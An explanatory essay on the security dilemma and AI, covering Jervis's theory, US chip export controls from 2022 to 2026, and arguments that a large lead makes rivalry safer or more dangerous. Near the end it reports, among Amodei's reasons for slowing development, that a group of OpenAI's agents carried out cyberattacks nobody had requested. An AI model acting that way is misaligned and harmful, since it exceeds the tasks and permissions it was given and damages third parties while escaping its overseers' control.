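# Does a Large Technological Lead in AI Ease or Worsen the Security Dilemma?

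## What is a security dilemma, and what does it mean to lead in AI?

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, so that both may end up worse off. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain arms build-ups, and sometimes wars, between states that did not want to fight. The idea now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2022 the United States adopted the goal of keeping as large a lead as possible over its rivals in advanced chips, the hardware that AI systems run on. Whether such a lead makes a rival more cautious or more frightened depends partly on what the rival wants and partly on what the leader is ahead in.

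### How self-protection alarms others

The political scientist John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, began with groups that live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". Scholars call this absence of any authority above states "anarchy". Since nobody else will reliably protect a state from attack, it gathers power of its own. Its neighbours cannot be certain what that power is for, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first state more reason to worry. In Herz's account, this can happen even if no state is greedy.

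Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) points out that a householder can make a home safer by barring the windows and alarm only burglars, whereas a state's gain in security often threatens others unintentionally. One of its examples is a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson wrote that if Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, and he counted much the same kind of railway as defensive in British hands and offensive in Russian ones.

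The security dilemma persists even between states that are content with what they have, because neither can be certain of the other's intentions. A government may believe that its rival is peaceful today, but the rival's leaders cannot bind their successors. Governments also tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis observed that governments that reason this way take a rival's objection as proof that the rival is aggressive, when it may simply be afraid.

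Making a rival less secure is not necessarily a mistake. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) takes up the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that Jervis's definition does not explain why a state should be troubled by reducing the security of others. A weaker rival may be easier to deter, that is, to convince that an attack would do it more harm than good. The problem arises if the rival responds in a way that leaves the first state no safer than before, or less safe. The effect of a large technological lead on the leader's own security therefore depends largely on how those behind it react.

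### Offence, defence and four situations

Jervis attributed changes in the dilemma's severity over time to two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, it can respond to a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. But if striking first gives a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid.

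The second variable is distinguishability, or how easily a state can tell a rival's defensive capability from an offensive one. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis was less pessimistic because many weapons are mainly offensive or mainly defensive, even if few are entirely so. A fort cannot cross a border, for example, while heavy mobile artillery is especially useful for destroying forts. Together the two variables produce four situations.

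| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell offence from defence** | The most dangerous case. Example: Europe before 1914, where leaders expected quick victory from attack and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. | A milder dilemma. Example: strong fortresses with field armies and mobile guns behind them, which could also support an attack. |
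| **Rivals can tell offence from defence** | No dilemma need arise, but aggression may pay. Example (hypothetical): both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and both become very good at hunting submarines. | The safest case. Example: both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines that neither can find. |

A missile submarine hidden at sea survives a surprise attack, so its owner keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarine-launched missiles are not suited to finding and sinking other submarines, and Jervis judged those of the 1970s probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. Each side could therefore add more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Anti-submarine weapons would endanger it, and a government that wanted to show restraint could decline to build them. But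 navies also want anti-submarine forces for ordinary purposes such as keeping shipping lanes open, so even this case is not entirely clear-cut.

Leaders' beliefs about technology can matter more than the technology itself. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage in the First World War. Jervis argued that if governments had understood this, early twentieth-century Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations. Instead, they acted as if it were in the most dangerous one.

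Chris Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, identified two uncertainties about AI that worsen the security dilemma: how armed forces will use it in battle, and how powerful it will eventually become. Military AI has advanced a good deal since then, but a government planning for a rival's capabilities a decade from now still has to guess at both.

### Two models with opposite advice

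Two models of how wars begin give opposite answers about whether a government should threaten or conciliate a rival whose intentions it cannot read. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, but warns that neither war fits its model exactly.

In the spiral model, one side threatens or punishes a frightened opponent, expecting it to behave better, but the opponent becomes more hostile and more willing to use force. The first side then decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, concludes that conciliation is safer than threats.

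In the deterrence model, the opponent is expansionist. It takes a concession as a sign of weakness and demands more, and when the other side finally stands firm, it dismisses the warning and goes too far. Firmness is therefore safer than conciliation in this model. The two models imply different effects for a large technological lead, which may persuade an expansionist state that aggression will fail or may threaten a frightened state and cause it to arm.

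According to Jervis, the two camps disagree less about theory than about what the other state wants, which is hard to discover. British officials in the 1930s often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted. The course of events does not settle the matter either. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. This looked like a spiral, but Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance, so their threats largely revealed a conflict that already existed. Similarly, a series of restrictions and countermeasures over AI chips would not by itself show that fear was driving either side.

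Governments both overestimate and underestimate hostility, though Jervis thinks they overestimate it more often. British leaders between the wars underestimated it. They were so worried about provoking Germany needlessly that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. The MIT handout suggests questions that can help in choosing between the models. One is whether the other state sees itself as an aggressor, because if it does, it will probably read a concession as weakness. Another is whether the concession would give the other state resources that let it take later what it cannot take now. This question applies to the sale of advanced chips, since a buyer can use them to build up its own strength.

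Theorists also disagree about how much power a state should want. According to *The Best Defense* in The National Interest, defensive realists expect states to struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, whereas offensive realists expect them to continue until they dominate their surroundings. Taliaferro (2000), in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, writes that offensive realists think anarchy gives states strong incentives to expand, while defensive realists think it does so only under certain conditions. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues in Gowan's summary in *A Calculus of Power* that a state keeps seeking more power because it cannot know what margin over its neighbours would be safe, or foresee what a rival will be capable of in a decade or two. This reasoning closely fits the goal of the largest possible technological lead, which sets no point at which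 the lead is enough.

### Four ways to lead in AI

A lead is the distance between a state and its nearest rival. The term means little unless one specifies what is being measured and in what unit, and at least four measures are in common use for AI.

- **Best models.** The leading state's laboratories build the most capable AI systems. The natural unit is months: how long the nearest rival takes to match them.
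- **Compute.** This is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Analysts can measure a lead by the quantity of chips or by chip generations, the successive designs that each improve on the last.
- **Use across the economy.** Here the question is how widely firms, hospitals and public offices put AI to work, for instance as a share of all firms.
- **Military use.** Armed forces can build AI into weapons, command centres and supply systems. No agreed unit exists, partly because AI systems, unlike ships or missiles, are difficult to count.

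These leads need not go together. If a laboratory in one country releases the best model in January and a laboratory in a second country matches it in August, the first country leads by seven months in models. But if its firms and armed forces take two years to adopt the new system and the second country's take two months, the second country leads in both kinds of use. Something similar happened with earlier weapons. Meserole notes that the major powers of the 1930s knew the general capabilities of mechanised artillery and aircraft, but nobody knew how armies would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

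A claim to be ahead in AI may reflect little more than the choice of measure. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, warns that artfully selected statistics can support almost any story. Its own review of the data was mixed but pointed to an American lead.

Of the four, use across the economy attracts the least alarm, but it may matter most in the long term. Scharre expects AI's more important advantages to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 percent and China six percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land surface. A state that lost out in that change has reason to worry about a rival's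 civilian use of AI as well as its weapons.

Chips matter to all four leads, though most directly to the first two. AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and advanced chips supply the computing power. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, describes them as crucial for training advanced models. Running a trained model also requires chips, whether the user is a bank, a hospital or an army. Supercomputers also have more traditional military uses. According to the US Department of Commerce, China's armed forces have used them to improve calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

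Chips are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. They are also physical objects, which a government can try to stop at a border far more easily than it can stop an idea. That makes them an obvious target for export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods, software or know-how abroad. Because chips are dual-use, a control meant to slow a rival's army is likely to slow its laboratories and businesses too.

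### An arms race or a technology race?

Scharre argues that the competition over AI, which politicians and journalists often call an arms race, is not one, at least in the strict sense. He relies on a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for simultaneous and abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. In Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, but rapid growth above the normal level is a common criterion.

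The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and interdependence, but Scharre found that they fell far short of the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that American military research and development on AI came to $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. This figure is a level of spending, not a rate of growth, and it predates the recent surge in AI. But even if that sum had doubled within a year, the whole budget would have risen by less than one percent as a result.

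A technology race is a broader contest in which states compete to develop AI and adopt it across their industries. Scharre thinks states may well be in one. Private companies make most of the investment, and most of that money does not go into weapons, so a technology race can intensify while military budgets grow at their usual pace.

A security dilemma can arise without an arms race. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions in combat and the machines proved faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might then automate more of its forces to keep up. The extra spending could be modest, but commanders on both sides would have less control over a war.

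## How did the largest possible lead become American policy, and what became of it?

Until 2022 the United States controlled exports of advanced chips on a sliding scale. It aimed to stay about two chip generations ahead of its rivals, and as they advanced, it let them buy better chips. Officials called this "n-2", meaning that if American firms had reached generation n, a rival could have the generation two steps behind. The policy treated a lead of that size as large enough, and American companies could sell any chips old enough to preserve it.

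The Biden administration abandoned that position in September 2022 and steadily tightened its rules until it left office in January 2025. President Donald Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened them. By December 2026, the goal remained more evident in official language than in the rules on chip sales.

### Sullivan's speech

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States had to revisit its "longstanding premise" of keeping only a relative advantage in certain key technologies (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as ...".

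Sullivan gave only a brief reason, the "foundational nature" of such chips, which the rest of the speech helps to explain. He described computing as a source of discoveries in virtually every scientific field, of economic growth and of military modernisation, so a country that led in chips could expect to lead in much else. He also spoke of a competitor that was determined to overtake the United States and would spend almost without limit to do so. He did not say how large a lead would be enough, but he also did not extend the goal to every technology. His only examples were chips, which makes this a goal about compute.

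Sullivan then turned to Russia. Earlier that year the United States and its allies had restricted technology exports so severely that, by his account, Russia was putting dishwasher chips into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only prevent the misuse of American technology but also harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. This is a more ambitious use of controls than the sliding scale, which was meant to preserve an American advantage, not to leave a rival weaker than before.

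The remarks were deliberate. Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Two weeks after the speech, the host of an event at Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked him how the administration's many technology measures fitted together, and he began his answer with Sullivan's speech (Brookings 2022).

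### The argument inside the administration

The decision was more than a year old by then. The fullest account is Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia's history of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), for which they interviewed 33 former administration officials. Many of these officials had reason to present their own choices favourably. According to them, the heads of the main national security departments approved an internal technology strategy paper by the summer of 2021. The NSC's technology staff had a first plan for the controls ready late that year and kept much of the work secret so that China would not learn how far it went.

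One of the two technical beliefs behind the plan was that AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power, and that the effect builds up over time. A modest early restriction would therefore have large consequences later, which was a reason to move fast.

The other was that a fixed gap between chip generations is a weak limit, because many older chips working together can match a few new ones. If each generation is twice as fast as the last, a chip two generations old does a quarter of the work of a new one, so 40,000 old chips linked together have roughly as much computing power as 10,000 new ones. Using older chips means paying more for hardware and electricity, but most officials assumed that China would find ways around those limits.

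This argument explains why a two-generation gap looked too small, but it does not show that only the largest possible gap would be enough. On the same assumption, a gap of five generations would require 32 old chips for each new one. Widening the gap makes catching up more expensive but not impossible. To prevent a rival from catching up, a government would also have to limit how many chips the rival can obtain, as the administration later tried to do. One former official compared its plans for restricting large clusters of chips worldwide to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

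The Treasury Department was the most vocal opponent. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. They expected China to catch up eventually whatever the United States did, and thought Washington would have more leverage in negotiations over AI if Chinese AI ran on American hardware in the meantime. If the United States cut off the supply, they argued, China would build its own chip industry and might end up nearly as capable and much less dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward their view, while the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC.

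The NSC replied that the dependence would not last. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was already working to replace foreign chips and software, so continued sales would help China's armed forces and hackers develop AI sooner. Research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Chhabra and several colleagues had worked, also suggested that China would struggle to make advanced chips alone, because it could not build the necessary machines. The two camps therefore disagreed mainly about how long China would need to replace American chips. If it needed only a few years, controls would sacrifice influence for a short delay, whereas the delay would be long if it needed decades.

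Biden sided with the NSC, reasoning that the United States should not supply technology that could endanger American lives. But because of the dispute and heavy lobbying by chipmakers, the administration introduced the controls more cautiously and planned to update them each year.

A crisis over Taiwan influenced the timing of the chip controls. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, which China claims, and China responded with large military exercises. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that the Chinese reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it was restricting sales of the A100 and H100, its most powerful processors, to China and Russia. The plan had existed for most of a year, and the crisis mainly made it easier to carry out, but outside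 observers could easily have taken the controls for retaliation over Taiwan.

### What the rules of October 2022 restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the main export controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips, to make them itself, and to build or maintain supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence to sell China the chips or the machines for making them, and the bureau would normally refuse it. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

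Earlier restrictions had mostly singled out particular buyers, such as companies with ties to China's armed forces. The new ones applied to the whole country, partly because chips are dual-use. A company that buys them for civilian work can resell them or rent out computing time, and the Chinese government encourages civilian firms and the military to share technology, a policy known as military-civil fusion. An American licensing officer has little chance of checking what happens inside a Chinese data centre. In Jervis's terms, chips have low distinguishability, and the United States dealt with the problem by treating every Chinese buyer as a possible military one.

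The other reason was the policy's aim, which Carnegie's interviewees described as slowing China's technological progress and winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Private companies build most of the leading models, so controls on military buyers alone would not have achieved this, even if officials could have identified every one of those buyers.

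### A small yard with a high fence

The administration accompanied the controls with assurances. Sullivan called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning that the United States would protect only a few critical technologies, but strictly. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Sullivan (2023) described the chip restrictions as tailored measures based on national security and rejected Beijing's description of them as a technology blockade. Yellen had said a week earlier that such measures were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation.

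These assurances do not directly contradict the goal of the largest possible lead. The size of the yard is how many technologies the United States restricts, while the lead is how far ahead it tries to stay in each. A government could in principle restrict very few technologies and still seek the widest possible lead in those. It can also widen a lead by advancing its own technology as well as by holding others back. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, described his department's work as "impediment over here and run faster over there". Running faster, which included the $52 billion that Congress had approved to revive American chipmaking, does not harm any other country's modernisation.

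Impeding a rival is harder to reconcile with what Yellen said. Sullivan had justified the new goal by arguing that chips underlie progress in almost every field. If he was right, holding China back in chips as far as possible would also hold back much of its economy, even if the list of restricted goods is short.

Controls meant to preserve the largest possible lead also tend to cover more products over time. Under the sliding scale, the threshold for restriction rose as technology improved, so older products steadily became available. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise the threshold, and in time ordinary products cross it. By 2023 the controls had reached some high-performing gaming chips. Even inside the administration, the slogan had no settled meaning. A former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that it meant "too many things to too many people".

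They conclude that Biden's team sought "competitive coexistence" with China instead of dominance. That seems a fair description of the policy as a whole, which included a good deal of diplomacy. It is less convincing for chips, where, by their own account, the administration stopped aiming for a sufficient lead and sought the largest possible one.

### Tightening, 2023 to January 2025

The first update came on 17 October 2023. The original rules had covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia had sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise close to the restricted models. The new rules dropped the test of connection speed and were based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Measuring performance relative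 to size made it harder to get around the limit by combining many small chips, the weakness that had worried the NSC in 2021.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau said it aimed to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military in threatening ways. But the licensing requirement still applied to all of China, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

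After restricting exports to China, the United States also restricted investment. In August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury to prohibit certain American investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology, and the Treasury issued the final rules in October 2024. China had plenty of capital of its own, and a former Treasury official told Carnegie that the restrictions were aimed at the scientific and engineering help that often comes with foreign investment.

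The administration tightened the chip controls again in September and December 2024. The December rules, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended American law to more foreign goods made with American technology. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors quickly.

Five days before Biden left office, the bureau published its most sweeping measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (2025). The policy had begun by limiting the quality of chips sold to China. The framework would also have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, with exceptions for close allies. It also introduced a control on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

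### Reversals, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which the government had never enforced. In April 2025 it had halted exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. But three months later it told the company that sales could resume, as Brooke Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology, which was essentially the argument the Treasury had made without success in 2022.

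The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month, on 23 July. In an opening statement, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the plan recommended denying adversaries access to advanced AI compute. This language goes further than Sullivan's but is less definite. A lead in compute grows when a rival gets fewer chips, but dominance can also mean that everybody, rivals included, depends on American products. On that reading, the H20 sales served the goal.

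The government also began to bargain with its export controls. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the new rule for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20. The bureau put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities (2026). Officials would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. The ceiling on processing performance for this review was more than four times the level at which the 2023 rules began to require a licence.

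To ship chips to China, an exporter had to show that American customers would not face delays and that the chips would not take up factory capacity needed for American orders. A laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment, and military buyers remained excluded. Shipments of any chip model to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

The rule's preamble cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". But the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in a way that would harm American security. An American lead of almost any size would meet that goal.

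Chinese companies then bought chips, though fewer than the rule allowed. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, however, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Beijing had itself restricted imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

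That same week the American government tightened the rules elsewhere. Chinese companies could rent chips over the internet from data centres in other countries instead of importing them. Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

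The new requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers or posts to social media users, because the bureau considers them less of a threat. With this exemption, the government is trying to separate civilian from military uses, an effort the October 2022 rules had treated as hopeless. The bureau's announcement, BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology (2026), credits the text to the NSC and the Treasury, even though the Treasury was the department that had argued hardest against the original controls.

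### Does the goal still hold?

The goal of the largest possible lead survives in official language, though in a looser form. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win. ("Super intelligence" is now the official American term for AI.) The site does not specify a margin, so winning could mean a small lead or a large one.

The current rules only partly reflect this goal. Chips above the January 2026 ceiling, including Nvidia's newest, still face a presumption of refusal, and the controls on chipmaking machines remain in force. In these areas the United States still seeks as wide a gap as it can get. But the H200 was only one generation behind Nvidia's leading chips when the government opened the way to its sale. Measured in generations, that is more generous than the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. The cap on quantity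 partly makes up for this by limiting how far a buyer can compensate for older chips by buying more of them, though the cap is half of the American total, which is still a great many chips.

American rules alone do not determine the size of the gap, either. In November 2026, hundreds of thousands of approved chips were sitting in Hong Kong, so China had less American computing power than Washington was willing to sell it.

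## How might a large lead make a rivalry safer?

Supporters of a large lead in AI often combine four arguments. A rival that falls far behind might give up, not dare to attack, or accept limits that it would refuse as an equal. The lead might also give the leader time to make its own systems safe. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), includes all four arguments, at least in outline. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States must reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, before China does.

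| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Discouragement** | Competing for the best models is very expensive. A state stops paying for a contest that it is sure to lose. A large lead convinces the rival that it will lose. | The rival stops trying to catch up. |
| **Deterrence** | A state attacks only if it expects to gain. A large lead in AI brings military superiority. The rival can see how far behind it is. | The rival does not attack, and neither side misjudges who would win. |
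| **Time for care** | Making powerful AI safe takes time. A leader that is barely ahead has none to spare. A leader that is far ahead will use some of its lead for safety. | The most advanced systems are safer. |
| **Bargaining from strength** | A state that may still win refuses limits. A state that knows it is losing accepts them. The winning side still offers terms. | A large lead makes an agreement possible. |

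Each argument is weakest at its last premise.

### Will a rival give up?

Aschenbrenner expects rivals to be discouraged late in the race, once the United States is clearly going to win. China and other adversaries will then "know they won't win," he writes, and will have to negotiate. They will draw that conclusion only if they believe the gap is permanent, and his own essay includes reasons to doubt that it is. He thought China could compete by stealing American algorithms and by building power supplies faster than the United States. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also predicted that dramatic American advances would alert China's leaders to the danger of falling behind, so early in the race they would spur an all-out Chinese effort rather than discourage one.

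Whether a gap looks permanent also depends on how long a rival expects the contest to last. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He considered this "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. A Chinese official who shared his timetable might conclude that the race was lost, while one who expected decades of competition would see the gap as temporary and have good reason to keep investing.

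So far Beijing has kept investing. Executives at Chinese AI laboratories fear falling further behind for lack of compute, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with those laboratories and would benefit from restrictions on them. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its main chip programmes began years before the American controls. Anthropic also objects to calling the competition a race, because there is no finish line at which one side conclusively wins. If that is right, a rival never reaches a point where it has certainly lost.

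Even a state that gave up on leading would have reasons to keep developing AI, since a second-best model can still run a factory or guide a drone. A large lead may therefore discourage a rival from trying to come first but do little to reduce its spending.

### Can a rival see how far behind it is?

Anthropic's paper imagines a 2028 in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and calls this lead "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Aschenbrenner's main example of what such a lead could do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just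 as decisive.

The Gulf War is better evidence that a technological lead wins wars than that it prevents them. Iraq had months to leave Kuwait while the coalition gathered, but stayed. Its leaders could count the coalition's tanks, but the sensors and guided weapons that decided the war were much harder to judge from outside.

AI is even harder to compare because progress lies in datasets, private code and companies' computing clusters, which outsiders cannot easily assess. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Outsiders can estimate a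 country's compute more easily, but they cannot infer from it what the country's best models can do.

A demonstration can show a rival how far behind it is. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software. With its help, developers of the Firefox web browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The word "suddenly" suggests that the analyst had not seen the gap before. A government that learns of its weakness this way may become more cautious, but it may already have made plans based on a mistaken estimate.

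Nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead can add to deterrence. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AI would enable a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge advantage in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The leader's own nuclear weapons already deter a major attack on it, so an AI lead would matter more for deterring lesser acts such as cyberattacks.

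Aschenbrenner disagrees. He expects superintelligence to find even the quietest submarines and greatly improve missile defence. But if he is right, the leader could threaten its rival's second-strike capability. He concedes that the incentives to strike first would, at least initially, be "tremendous".

### Would faster development make the balance clearer?

Kreps argues that because AI capabilities are hard to compare, it might be safer to develop AI faster. Her essay, *Racing Toward Clarity*, starts from Jervis's observation that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. She compares the present with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. By analogy, she thinks the most dangerous period for AI is the one before artificial general intelligence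 (AGI) arrives, when governments expect a transformation but do not know how close their rivals are. Faster development would shorten that period and leave fewer opportunities to miscalculate.

She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and to predict how an opponent would interpret a military move. If rivals' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other, even when their aims conflicted.

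All this depends on some transparency. Kreps assumes that the main governments and companies can see a moderate amount of one another's work, such as published test results and the scale of their computing. She suggests monitoring compute and energy use to verify it. But she recognises that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Seeking the largest possible lead makes this problem worse, because a leader protects its lead partly by hiding its methods. Aschenbrenner, for instance, wants to lock down American laboratories so that China cannot steal theirs. That may well be sensible, but it prolongs the ambiguity that worries Kreps.

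Kreps also argues for speed, which is different from arguing for a lead. Two states that advanced quickly side by side, each able to follow the other's progress, would fit her argument better than one that got so far ahead that its rival could no longer follow its progress. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety.

### Would a leader use its lead to be careful?

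Aschenbrenner and Amodei think a large lead would allow a country to slow down. Aschenbrenner thinks that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race ahead. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable.

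Amodei used similar figures in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months on safety and still be in front. He preferred to widen the gap with export controls rather than by moving faster, since moving faster leaves the leader less time to be careful. He also said that the plan might be futile.

The reasoning, which game theorists have also modeled formally, requires a large lead. If the leader pauses for six months while its rival continues, a 24-month lead shrinks to 18 months, but a six-month lead disappears. In May 2026, Anthropic said only that the American lead in models was "at least several months".

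By September 2026 Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the only step in his plan that Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In 2025 he had described a leader giving up part of its advantage, but he now wanted competitors to slow down together so that none of them would have to give up theirs.

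Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. In November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

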